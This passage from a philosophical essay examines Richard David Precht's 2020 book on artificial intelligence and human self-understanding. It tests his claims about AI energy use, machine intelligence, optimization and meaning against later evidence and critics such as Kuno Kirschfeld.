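# Richard David Precht on AI, Human Self-Understanding and the Meaning of Life

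## Why does Precht think AI raises the question of what humans are?

Richard David Precht, born in 1964, is a German philosopher and writer, and an honorary professor of philosophy and aesthetics at the Hanns Eisler academy of music in Berlin. He has a far larger audience than most philosophers. By his publisher's account, every book since *Wer bin ich – und wenn ja, wie viele?* (Who Am I, and If So, How Many?) has been a bestseller, and his work has appeared in more than 40 languages. Since 2012 he has presented the philosophy series *Precht* on ZDF, a German public television channel, and he discusses politics and society each week with the talk-show host Markus Lanz in the podcast *Lanz & Precht*. His essay *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* (Artificial Intelligence and the Meaning of Life, 2020) is about what AI does to people's understanding of themselves. *Freiheit für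 alle* (Freedom for All, 2022) is about the end of work as we knew it and the case for an unconditional basic income. In *Auserzählt?* (roughly "Told Out?", October 2026), he argues that AI is abolishing culture.

Precht counts the 2020 essay as the second part of a trilogy on digital change, between a general survey of how society is changing and the book on work. In its preface he asks what AI does to our image of ourselves and of humanity, what meaning it gives to people's lives and what meaning it takes away, and what limits a society must set if its future is to be humane. He tells readers at the outset that he will not explain how AI works or describe its many uses. That is a fair restriction for an essay on self-understanding, but several of his later claims depend on what machines can and cannot do, and readers have to look elsewhere to check them.

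Precht wrote the essay in the winter of 2019–20 and had not finished it when the coronavirus pandemic began. The book appeared in June 2020. For more than a decade, he writes, people in the West had feared computer viruses more than real ones, and then a real one brought the world economy to a halt. Good news in the spring of 2020 meant a falling curve, unlike in the visions of Silicon Valley, where every curve rises. Precht thinks the pandemic reminded people that they are vulnerable bodies who need one another. In his view, this makes them "the other of artificial intelligence", beings best understood by their contrast with computers. But the example is less one-sided than he makes it, because lockdowns also moved offices, schools and families onto video calls, so people met their need for company partly through computers.

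### Two lines, two exits

The first chapter, "Zwei Linien" (Two Lines), begins at the literature festival lit.Cologne in 2019, where Precht discussed whether the Earth could still be saved with the climate scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber and the Green politician Robert Habeck. Precht said he saw two great, almost evolutionary movements. In the first, people try to break out of economic growth and rediscover living nature as more than a stock of resources. He said this movement sooner or later pushes towards overcoming capitalism, and that anyone who does not want that must accept the alternative, which is overcoming the human being. In this second movement, Homo sapiens sheds its biology, becomes "posthuman" and looks for its future on other data carriers, with the promise of immortality. Transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including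 ageing and death, is part of this second movement. The audience grew restless, and Precht remarks that some of them might have given up capitalism but none wanted to overcome the human being.

The two lines of the title are unlimited technical progress and the unchecked destruction of the natural conditions of life, and Precht tells their histories side by side. AI got its name at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. A few years later, the American biologist Barry Commoner was denouncing the medical damage from nuclear tests. Greenpeace began in 1971, and a year later the Club of Rome published *The Limits to Growth*, a study of industry, population and raw materials that did not yet include the energy use of future computers. In the same period, Intel presented the first microprocessor. While Western Europeans were founding Green parties, Japan was launching a national project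 to advance AI. Precht counts more than ten million robots on Earth by 2020, compared with 400,000 elephants, 30,000 rhinos and 20,000 lions.

Both histories began in the same decades and the same culture, among rather similar people, yet Precht sees no real connection between them. Environmentalists rarely discuss how technology might change the human species, and people who debate AI rarely discuss energy, mining or carbon dioxide. He compares humanity to a madman who knows that his cellar is on fire and works all the more feverishly on his attic, to be nearer to heaven. He also criticizes the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent machines. Bostrom writes of a compassionate and triumphant use of humanity's cosmic endowment, and Precht objects that this compassion doesn't extend to any present social problem, let alone an ecological one.

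The separation was never quite complete. Precht himself mentions Greenpeace's campaign for "green IT", which targeted Apple and Hewlett-Packard. The separation has weakened considerably since 2020. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, now publishes regular projections of the electricity that AI will need, and newspapers report them. The other half of his complaint, that ecologists seldom ask what kind of being the technology is meant to produce, still holds.

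Precht offers no argument that the two exits are the only ones, and he himself fears a third outcome, in which humanity neither reforms its economy nor leaves its biology behind and simply disappears. A fourth is regulation. Acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer appear in his chronicle as alarms that shook the belief in growth. Governments responded by limiting sulphur emissions and the chemicals that destroy ozone, and the countries that did so remained capitalist. Governments also have room for choice in how data centres are powered. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that by the end of the decade the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal to supply nearly half of the energy for AI data centres in China, and renewable sources to cover around 70% in the European Union.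 All three want AI and growth, but their energy sources depend a good deal on national choices and on the fuels available to each.

Precht could reply that such repairs deal with one pollutant or one region at a time while the total keeps rising, and that the 70% in Kitson's title is a worldwide figure. Regulation is therefore a real option, but it has not yet been enough. The choice he put to the Cologne audience is a false one if "overcoming capitalism" means abolishing private enterprise and markets, and much less stark if it means giving up growth as an end in itself, which could be done through a wide range of reforms. His later work suggests the second meaning. In *Freiheit für alle*, Precht proposes a new social deal for an automated economy, with a basic income and a society built around meaning instead of wage labour, and he asks how people can use this freedom without harming the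 economy. He even thinks business is more ready for this deal than the majority of every party group in the German parliament. But he also criticizes the World Economic Forum's 2020 "Great Reset" for assuming that capitalism could stay as it was and simply be called "responsible".

The second exit, moving minds onto data carriers, also has a difficulty, which supports Precht's position. Those minds would still need electricity, metals and cooling, so leaving biology behind would not free anybody from the problem of resources. The posthuman route is a way out of the ecological crisis only if its machines can run within the same limits.

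### The electricity forecast

Precht writes that, if researchers at the Technical University of Dresden are right, the World Wide Web will use as much electricity in 2030 as the whole world population used in 2011. Since 2030 is only four years away, we can already see roughly how this forecast will turn out.

World electricity consumption in 2011 can serve as the yardstick, and it can be estimated from recent figures. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the IEA's total for 2025 as 28,200 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). The IEA expects demand to grow by about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year up to 2030, which is about 50% more than the average yearly increase over the past decade, so that average was about 730. Subtracting fourteen years of growth at that rate, a little over 10,000 terawatt-hours, leaves about 18,000 for 2011.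 The true figure may be somewhat higher if demand grew more slowly in the early 2010s, but this estimate is precise enough for the argument.

In November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 in its Stated Policies Scenario, Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is about one eighteenth of the Dresden figure of 18,000.

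The comparison covers only data centres, but the web also needs networks to carry the data and devices to display it. TAB, the office that assesses technology for the German parliament, put the yearly consumption of Germany's data centres at around 16 terawatt-hours and that of its telecommunications networks at about 7.3. If the same ratio held worldwide, networks would raise the total for 2030 to some 1,460 terawatt-hours. If phones, computers and televisions then doubled that, which is a generous assumption, the total would be just under 3,000, or about a sixth of what the forecast requires. That total also counts every data centre as part of the web, although many do work that has little to do with it.

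The Dresden forecast also looks implausible when compared with expected world consumption. Down To Earth reports that the IEA expects the whole world to use 33,600 terawatt-hours in 2030. The web would have to use more than half of that, leaving the rest for all industry, heating, cooling, lighting and transport. The IEA's number is also a projection, and projections about AI have a poor record. But it starts from actual consumption of 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, as reported in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and looks only five years ahead. An error large enough to make the Dresden forecast correct is hardly conceivable.

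Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, had calculated that communication technology could use as much as 51% of the world's electricity in 2030, nearly the share Precht cited. This was their worst case, in which networks and data centres did not become efficient enough. Anders Andrae has since revised the predictions down, according to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, though the old figures still circulate without their context. By the time Precht was writing, forecasts varied widely. Franz (2021), in *Energiebedarf und Treibhausgasemissionen der Digitalisierung*, found predictions for 2030 that ranged from a 1.6-fold to a fifteenfold increase in the energy demand of digital technology, depending on assumptions about efficiency, technical leaps and data traffic. Precht hedged somewhat with "if one believes", but he gave his readers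 no range and chose a number from the high end.

His wider point about resources does not depend on that number. Precht grants that AI may help a company like Google cool its servers with less power, but he argues that such savings count only if total consumption falls. So far he has been right. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, from the IEA, reports that electricity use per AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy, yet data centres used 17% more electricity that year, while total world demand grew by 3%. More people are using AI, and they are using it for heavier work, such as running agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Carbon emissions follow a similar pattern. If electricity use doubles by 2030 and emissions rise by 70%, as Kitson reports, each unit of electricity will cause about 15% less carbon dioxide, but total emissions will still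 rise.

Ericsson, which sells network equipment and has an interest in a favourable result, is more hopeful. It forecasts that renewable energy will help cut the footprint of the whole information and communications sector, including manufacturing, from a peak of just under 800 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent in 2020 to around 700 million in 2030. It also expects the sector's electricity use to rise until 2030, but assumes that growth, which sped up in recent years mainly because of AI, will slow to its earlier rate after 2025. The IEA, by contrast, expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030.

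World electricity consumption is due to grow by 5,400 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2030, and data centres account for roughly 500 of those, less than a tenth. Part of the rest, such as electric transport, replaces the burning of oil. Nobody can therefore blame AI for most of the ecological destruction that Precht describes.

Besides electricity use, Precht criticises how electronic devices are made and discarded. He describes the toxic dust and water shortages from lithium mining in Chile, Bolivia and Argentina, and the children who carry sacks of ore in the cobalt mines of the Congo. He also describes Ghana, where more than 150,000 tonnes of electronic scrap from Germany alone end up and very poor people search the dumps for anything they can sell. A mistaken forecast about power stations doesn't weaken these criticisms, but they concern phones, laptops and batteries far more than AI.

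Precht partly concedes this. He writes that AI is only one consumer of resources among many, but it matters more to him as a symbol of progress as such, and so of an old way of thinking applied to new problems. This leads him from ecology to the question of what humans are, because growth counts as progress only if the gains in human life outweigh the losses in nature and resources, and nobody can judge that without some idea of what is good for human beings. Those who dream of leaving biology behind have such an idea, since they see people as unfinished machines, but Precht thinks it is the wrong one. He calls the present confusion about ecology and technology a crisis of reason, because societies no longer seem to know what reasonable progress would be. In his view, a debate about technology cannot do justice to human beings if it leaves out meaning, the context that makes people's actions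 beyond bare survival intelligible. Bringing meaning back into the debate, he says, requires asking above all "Wohin?" (where to?) and "Wozu?" (what for?).

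## What is a human being, if not an inferior computer?

Precht answers those who see humans as unfinished machines in the second chapter of his 2020 essay, "Das Andere der künstlichen Intelligenz" (The Other of Artificial Intelligence). He begins with Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in 1977 that the most important question about the computer was probably what it had done and would continue to do to people's view of themselves and their place in the universe. The quotation is useful to Precht because Simon built such machines, so nobody can dismiss the question as a humanist's worry.

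Without its polemic, Precht's argument runs as follows:

1. For about 2,500 years, people in the West have defined themselves by *logos*, the Greek word for reason, speech and calculation, and so by what separates them from nature.
2. Machines now calculate and recognise patterns better than people do.
3. Anyone who keeps the old definition must therefore count humans as deficient machines.
4. But human intelligence runs on emotion, intuition, association and values, and logic is only a small part of it.
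5. So we should understand humans as the other of AI: sensitive, vulnerable beings who need resonance, a responsive relation to the world and to other people, and who tell their lives as stories.

### The critique of logos

Precht traces the old definition of the human being to Greek thinkers of the fifth and fourth centuries BC, who declared mind, reason and calculation the essence of humanity and treated plants and animals as trivial by comparison. In their view, logos gave people a share in a higher order of being, though Precht suspects that this order may be a fiction of vertebrate brains. He writes that people have moved further from the rest of nature with each millennium since. They used reason to disenchant the world and became so taken with themselves that they lost sight of what they were. He sees the latest generation of this "Logos sect" in Silicon Valley, where people hope to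 scan brains into computers or improve them with drugs and implants. They regard humans as incomplete machines, though they could just as well take humans as the standard and find machines incomplete.

Better machines don't obviously make humans deficient. Aeroplanes fly faster than swallows, and nobody thinks less of swallows for it. The conclusion follows only because the old definition also ranked humans above animals for having more reason. Anyone who accepts that rule must still accept it when something with even more reason comes along. Precht is most convincing here because his argument doesn't depend on what machines feel or understand, only on their doing better at the tasks people had used to prove their own standing. He thinks the resulting wound drives people to optimize themselves to keep up.

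His history is less convincing. Aristotle called humans the animals that have logos, which places them within nature as well as apart from it. In the eighteenth century David Hume called reason the slave of the passions, and Schopenhauer later put the will before the intellect. Precht could reply that he means the dominant self-image, not every philosopher's view. His argument only requires that many people today rank themselves and others by intellect, which is hard to deny in societies that sort children by exam results.

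The philosopher Rüdiger Safranski describes the same wound in *Die vierte Kränkung* (The Fourth Wound, 2026), where AI is the fourth blow to human pride after the three Freud listed: Copernicus's astronomy, Darwin's theory of evolution and Freud's own theory of the unconscious. According to TITEL kulturmagazin's *Rüdiger Safranski* (2026), a review of the book, Safranski defends the uniqueness of the creative human mind and insists that AI can only calculate, not think. Precht mostly gives up defending reasoning as uniquely human and looks elsewhere for what makes us human, so advances in AI do less to undermine his view.

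### Piaget and Knuth as witnesses

Precht argues that logic is a small part of human intelligence. He quotes the Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget as saying that intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do, and adds that logic helps in few such situations, and only from a certain age. In his view, common sense depends as much on feeling one's way into a situation, guided by values, as on being rational. He calls for a "critique of cortical reason", a play on Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*.

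Piaget's theory of child development fits awkwardly with Precht's argument, because it treats abstract logical thought as the last and highest stage. Strict reasoning can also be important even if it is rare. A doctor may work by intuition all day and still need one careful inference to get a dose right. Precht cites no experiments in this chapter for his picture of human thought. It is plausible as a description of how people mostly think, but it doesn't establish how much depends on the strict reasoning they do less often.

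Precht also quotes Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, who observes that AI can do almost everything that takes "thinking" but hardly anything that people and animals do "without thinking", which is somehow much harder. Researchers call a closely related observation Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, one of the futurists whom Precht mocks in his first chapter. The observation reverses the Greek ranking, because the calculation that philosophers admired proved easier to automate than walking across a cluttered room.

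In his remark, Knuth also concedes most of what we call thinking to machines. Yet Precht says in the same chapter that better pattern recognition and more powerful statistics are still a long way from genuine intelligence. He can hold both views only if genuine intelligence is something other than success at tasks that require thought. We therefore need to separate his claims about what machines can do from his claims about what humans are, because evidence from 2026 can test the claims about machines much more directly.

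### What machines can do in December 2026

Precht writes that AI visionaries since the 1960s have repeatedly promised human-level intelligence within a decade and have failed every time. He is right about the past. In 1965, for example, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2026, however, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much too late. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics and one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that the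 mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Such a proof came on 20 November 2026, and a week earlier forecasters had still expected it in 2035, according to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Whether human-level intelligence has arrived depends on what one means by it. OpenAI announced the era of artificial general intelligence in September 2026 based on a single test score, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, but the organisation that built the test declined to agree. So Precht's sceptics haven't lost the argument about general intelligence. But past failed forecasts no longer give much reason to expect the next one to fail.

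The test, ARC-AGI-3, comes close to Piaget's description of intelligence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an AI system enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. It has to explore, work out the goal, build a model of the rules and plan its moves. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and humans can solve all of them. Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026) reports that the best AI system scored 0.50% when the test appeared in March 2026.

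Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. That setup also preserves the models' hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

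ARC Prize found that, on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The systems were therefore not simply trying everything until something worked. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. If intelligence is what people use when they don't know what to do, machines now have a fair amount of it.

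Precht still has a good answer. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world, and that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. A player may not know what to do, but each game has correct moves and rewards them. Someone who wonders whether to leave a job or a marriage often doesn't know what to want. Piaget's phrase also covers that situation, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

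Even when judged as computers, humans also have the advantage of being very economical to run. A full run of the test cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings, whereas ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a human brain through one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The comparison is loose because the first figure is the price of a whole series of games, while the second covers only the energy for one.

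The proof of the Riemann hypothesis tests a different claim, that statistics and pattern recognition do not amount to genuine intelligence. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They released the result as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and found no errors.

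Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The name refers to a move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which commentators first took for a mistake but which turned out to be brilliant. Claude learned its abilities from patterns in data, and whatever separates such a system from genuine intelligence did not stop it from contributing to mathematics at the highest level. If "genuine intelligence" means solving new and difficult problems, Precht's claim about statistics is wrong.

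It may survive in a narrower form. Mathematics is the purest form of logos, where Precht no longer wants humans to compete. Williams considers it possible that models' ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so that they solve the hardest problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. That would fit Knuth's old remark rather well.

Knuth has since become less sceptical. In a paper quoted by Willison (2026), he reports that Claude solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, and says he will have to revise his opinions about generative AI. AI Beat's *Shock! Shock!* adds that Claude found the construction in about an hour, while Knuth wrote the proof himself. None of this contradicts the remark in Precht's essay, according to which machines could already do most thinking. But Knuth now also praises the advance in "creative problem solving",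 and it is harder for Precht to concede creativity to machines than calculation.

### Knowing, explaining and understanding

Precht says that computers cannot know their own knowledge. He writes that AlphaGo did not remotely understand what it was doing, could not explain it, and did not grasp what Go is, why people play it, or why they play at all. He is right that AlphaGo could not explain its moves, because it had no language in which to give reasons. This is no longer true of computers in general, since current models can give reasons for a move in Go and discuss at length why people enjoy games.

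AI systems can also keep track of what they have learned. While playing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans. In a maze game, with a setup that let it run code, it wrote a small program to check its predictions against what happened, according to ARC Prize. In a practical sense, this is knowledge about its own knowledge. Precht may have meant conscious awareness of knowing something, but AlphaGo's inability to explain itself is not good evidence that it lacks such awareness, since a conscious being may also be unable to explain what it does.

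Explanation remains a weak point, however. Landymore (2026) writes in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Riemann proof would fill some 60,000 pages, and Alpöge admitted that he couldn't produce a readable version. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Even when a model gives a clear explanation, nobody can be sure that it matches how the model got its answer. People have this problem too, since they often invent reasons for what they did.

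Precht says that humans, unlike computers, do not think by rules, and that their decisions are not confined by a fixed objective. The first contrast was out of date when he wrote it. His own first chapter already describes neural networks that learn from experience and generalise. Engineers design how such a network is trained, but they don't write the rules it ends up using. The second contrast is stronger, because engineers do train these systems towards fixed measures of success.

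Philosophers disagree about whether a system that can explain Go also understands it, mainly because they mean different things by understanding. Some consider it an ability, which a person or machine has if they can explain something, apply it to new cases and notice mistakes. Tests can show how much of this ability a machine has, and in many fields it is now a great deal. Others think that understanding also requires experience, and that nobody fully grasps why people play unless they know what it is like to be bored or to enjoy winning.

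John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, is the best-known argument against understanding in machines. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones he receives. People outside take him for a fluent speaker, yet he understands none of the messages, and Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. Critics replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese as a whole. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand a word. Tests of behaviour cannot settle this dispute, because both sides expect the same behaviour.

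Wenger (2026), in *Book Review*, accuses Safranski of citing Searle while ignoring more than four decades of criticism, and of merely asserting that machines cannot have minds because they are not alive. He compares this with Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered evolution independently of Darwin but denied that it alone could have produced the human mind. The charge also applies to part of Precht's chapter, where he states without argument that computers lack knowledge of themselves. Precht would do better to say that AlphaGo had nothing at stake, since it had no body to feed and no reputation to lose, and winning changed nothing for it. This point about what matters to a being supports his account of humans much better than a claim about what machines can't do.

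### Does the contrast define humans?

Precht criticises people who measure themselves against machines. But defining humans as "the other of AI" does the same by looking for whatever is least like a machine. If humans are whatever computers are not, engineers can change the definition of humanity with their next model. Someone who had defined people by intuition in 2015 would have struggled to defend that definition a year later, when AlphaGo played Move 37. A definition based on storytelling now faces a similar problem, since Precht himself says in *Auserzählt?* that machines are taking over storytelling. The old definition of humans as "the other of nature" should also have been a warning, because Darwin showed how much humans share with other animals.

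Precht's best reply is that AI only prompts the new self-understanding. Comparing ourselves with AI helps us see where to look, but what we find is true of people whether or not computers exist. Humans were vulnerable and needed one another before AI, and they still will even if machines take over every task. The same reply applies to storytelling. A model can write a moving autobiography, but a person who tells the story of their own life has to go on living it, and may live differently because of how they tell it. This defence keeps the content of the definition but gives up the slogan that humans are "the other" of AI. If engineers one day built a machine that could suffer, the slogan would no longer be true, though humans would be just as vulnerable as before.

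Another difficulty is that sensitivity and vulnerability do not distinguish humans from dogs, which also feel pain, fear death in some fashion and pine for company. Precht welcomes this similarity. In his preface he regrets that many people had come to feel more closely related to their smartphones than to animals and plants, and he wants to undo the division that the Greeks made. He can also fairly say that a good account of humans can include important features that other creatures share, such as having a heart.

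But his title question concerns the meaning of life, which dogs do not ask about, so he does need something specific to humans. The only candidate on his list is that people tell their lives as stories. Stories need language, which Precht counts among the gifts of logos. The specifically human part of his definition is therefore logos again, in its older and wider sense of speech, now serving a vulnerable animal that wants its life to make sense. His critique applies to a culture that reduced logos to calculation, not to logos as such, which people need in order to tell the stories that, on his account, they draw meaning from.

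## Why does he reject optimization, and what does he think makes life meaningful?

Precht objects to optimizing human life because humans are animals that want their lives to make sense, and they don't obviously need to become faster or cleverer for that. Optimization means improving something against a fixed measure. Engineers can optimize an engine's fuel consumption because everybody agrees what an engine is for, but there is no such agreement about human life. Precht thinks people now borrow the measure for their own lives from computers.

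### Keeping up with machines

Precht writes that anyone who accepts that measure has to optimize to avoid being left behind. He mentions nootropics, drugs meant to raise mental performance, and brain implants that would turn people into superior cyborgs. He also mocks the idea of a "casting" in the fertility clinic, where the best sperm would meet the most beautiful eggs.

Nobody could win this race, which supports his point. A child conceived from selected sperm and eggs this month would come of age in 2045, whereas AI systems made their leap on ARC-AGI-3 within six months. Drugs and implants work sooner, but they would have to keep improving as fast as computers do. Optimizing oneself to beat other people works little better. If every candidate takes the same pill before an exam, the ranking stays roughly the same and they all have the side effects.

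However, this argument only applies to people who want to keep up. A transhumanist may want a better memory or 150 healthy years for their own sake, not to compete with machines. Precht also welcomes AI in medicine, so he needs a way to tell treatment from enhancement, and the same technology can do both. A brain implant might let a paralysed woman speak to her family again, or give a healthy trader an advantage over other traders. The implant serves a purpose the woman already has, while the trader is competing for a place in somebody else's ranking. But a healthy pianist might want steadier hands just to play Schubert better. Precht is therefore objecting to a motive, which gives him no reason to reject every enhancement.

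### Rats, helmsmen and profits

Precht told the news magazine *Der Spiegel* in August 2020 that Silicon Valley takes its picture of humans from cybernetics and sees them as learning organisms that work by reflex, like rats in a laboratory. Kirschfeld (2020), in *Das schiefe Bild des Richard David Precht*, quotes the remark and replies that Precht has not understood cybernetics. Kuno Kirschfeld is a biophysicist and former director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, so he knows the field well but is also defending his own discipline.

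Cybernetics is the study of how systems steer themselves. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948 after the Greek word for helmsman. A helmsman compares the ship's heading with the intended course, moves the rudder to reduce the difference and checks the compass again. A refrigerator regulates its temperature in the same way, and the eye regulates the light on the retina by widening or narrowing its pupil. Biologists could use the engineers' mathematics for such loops to work out, for example, when one becomes unstable, which is useful in medicine. Kirschfeld adds that nobody ever thought control loops explain all human behaviour.

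He is right that Precht confuses reflexes with control loops. A reflex runs from stimulus to response and stops, while a control loop checks its own result. The laboratory rat belongs to behaviourism, the school of psychology in which B. F. Skinner trained animals with rewards. But "nobody ever" is too strong. In 1973 the American control theorist William Powers argued in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* that all behaviour works as a control loop.

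Neither man shows what people in Silicon Valley believe about human beings. Engineers do train many AI systems by reward, rather as Skinner trained rats, and social media companies adjust what they show according to what users click on. But an engineer can do this work without believing that people function that way. Precht would have a stronger argument if he focused on how companies treat people, because a business that records only clicks will treat its users as animals that click, whatever its staff believe. How people see themselves still matters, however. In an interview with the Universitätsklinikum Heidelberg (2021), the psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs argues that if people see themselves as products of their genes, neurons and brain algorithms, they give up the freedom they need to shape their lives and come to think that expert systems should decide for them.

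Precht also writes that nearly all AI aims at more control and bigger profits, and that most technical research, even at universities, is a search for new business models. Kirschfeld responds by pointing to the 735 papers that the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems listed for 2016 to 2018. Some of its researchers built a robot arm with artificial muscles that learned by trial and error to return table-tennis balls, which has no obvious business model. Others worked on a microscopic swimmer made from a red blood cell that carries a cancer drug. A bacterium propels it and a magnetic field steers it. One institute's papers can't show what most research is for, but Precht gives no count either, and he should not have written that AI is "solely" about economic gain.

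How a technology is used matters more here than the motives behind it. Kirschfeld lists programs that infer people's emotions from their faces and behaviour as harmless curiosities, but an employer could use them to watch its staff. The European Union thought this likely enough to ban their use in workplaces, except for medical and safety purposes.

Two of Kirschfeld's other objections fail. Precht accuses the "apostles of superintelligence" of ignoring a warning by the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote that people believe they may, and even must, do whatever they are able to do. Kirschfeld replies that Cyber Valley, the research network around Tübingen and Stuttgart, has an ethics board with a member from the climate movement Fridays for Future. The board is to the network's credit, but it isn't evidence about the Californians Precht had in mind. Kirschfeld also claims that Apple, Google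 and Facebook are information technology companies, not AI companies. This was plainly wrong about Google even in 2020, and Precht was right to treat it as a leading AI company. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and its researchers had published the design behind today's language models in 2017.

Kirschfeld's best objection concerns the book's last ten pages. There, after more than 200 pages of criticism, Precht writes that of course there is nothing wrong with AI that maintains factory machines, and that AI is just as welcome in medicine. He says he has mentioned these benefits only occasionally because they have no bearing on the question of the meaning of life.

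Precht is entitled to limit his subject, but he does so unevenly. His first chapter discusses cobalt mines and the web's electricity use at length, though they have no more to do with the meaning of life than hospitals do. Medicine can also affect how meaningful a life is. A man who survives cancer because a program spotted the tumour early may see his daughter grow up, and that could well be the most meaningful part of his life. Precht could rightly answer that medicine gives people time and leaves them to find the meaning themselves, but anyone asking whether AI makes lives better or worse has to count that extra time as a benefit.

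### Meaning against happiness

Precht's account of a meaningful life starts from a contrast between meaning and happiness. In the description of his essay, subjective meaning is the most important value in human life and far more than the sum of happy moments. According to UKLitAg's *Artificial Intelligence and the Meaning of Life*, a summary for foreign publishers, he thinks advocates of AI pursue the wrong goal when they program machines to meet supposed criteria for happiness.

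Good arguments support the contrast. The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to be connected for life because they want to write the novel or raise the child, not merely feel as if they had. Measuring happiness as a running total also ignores the order of experiences. Given two lives with the same number of happy hours, most people would choose one that rises from misery to contentment over one that declines from contentment to misery.

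The second example also fits Precht's claim that people make meaning by telling their lives as stories, because a story depends on order. In his preface, Precht calls meaning the most important prop in the film of one's own life, and he describes the spring of 2020 as a time when the filming stopped. People no longer got the usual responses from others, everyday life stalled, and individuals and even whole societies suddenly saw themselves from a distance. He thinks people notice their life story mainly when it becomes doubtful.

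The British philosopher Galen Strawson says that he has no sense of his life as a story, and that people like him can live perfectly well. If he is right, storytelling is a common way to find meaning but not a necessary one. Precht can accept this and keep most of his view, since he also relies on resonance, and someone may enjoy deep friendships without ever thinking of them as part of a story.

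The word "subjective" is more problematic. A man might track his sleep, take nootropics, hope to upload his mind and find all of this deeply meaningful. If meaning is whatever a person experiences as meaningful, Precht has no grounds for telling him that he is wasting his life. Yet according to the book's description, Precht shows which relations to the world give people a feeling of meaning and which do not, so he must believe that human nature sets some limits. On this reading, meaning is subjective because each person has to feel it, but the conditions for feeling it are largely the same for everybody. That is reasonable, but it turns his critique of optimization into a psychological prediction that people who live by scores will sooner or later find their lives empty. He would need evidence for this, and some people who organize their lives around measured performance, such as marathon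 runners, would disagree.

Towards the end of the book, Precht gives the answer promised in the title. He writes that the meaning of life is life itself, "not in the biological but in the existential sense". Kirschfeld wonders whether any reader will find this helpful.

The sentence does rule some things out. Staying alive is not enough, since that would be the biological sense. If life itself is the point, people also do not live to serve something else, such as a divine plan, economic growth or the birth of a superior machine intelligence. Some futurists see humanity as a stage on the way to such machines, so Precht is attacking a position that people actually hold. He also gives people a reason not to treat their present years merely as preparation for a digital afterlife.

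Precht's formula is much less useful as advice for a particular decision. The existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student in occupied France who could not decide whether to join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who had nobody else. Sartre told him only that he was free and had to choose. He thought any general doctrine would leave the student just as alone with the decision, and Precht's formula does too. Kirschfeld is right that it guides hardly anyone, but if meaning is subjective, no author could supply the answer he finds missing. Precht is more useful when he is specific, as in the description of his new book, *Auserzählt?*, which lists art, education and creativity as things that used to give life meaning.

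### Should anyone program morality?

Precht wants the law to forbid all "ethical programming", by which he means building rules into a machine so that it makes moral decisions about people. He thinks such programming cannot succeed and would make society less humane.

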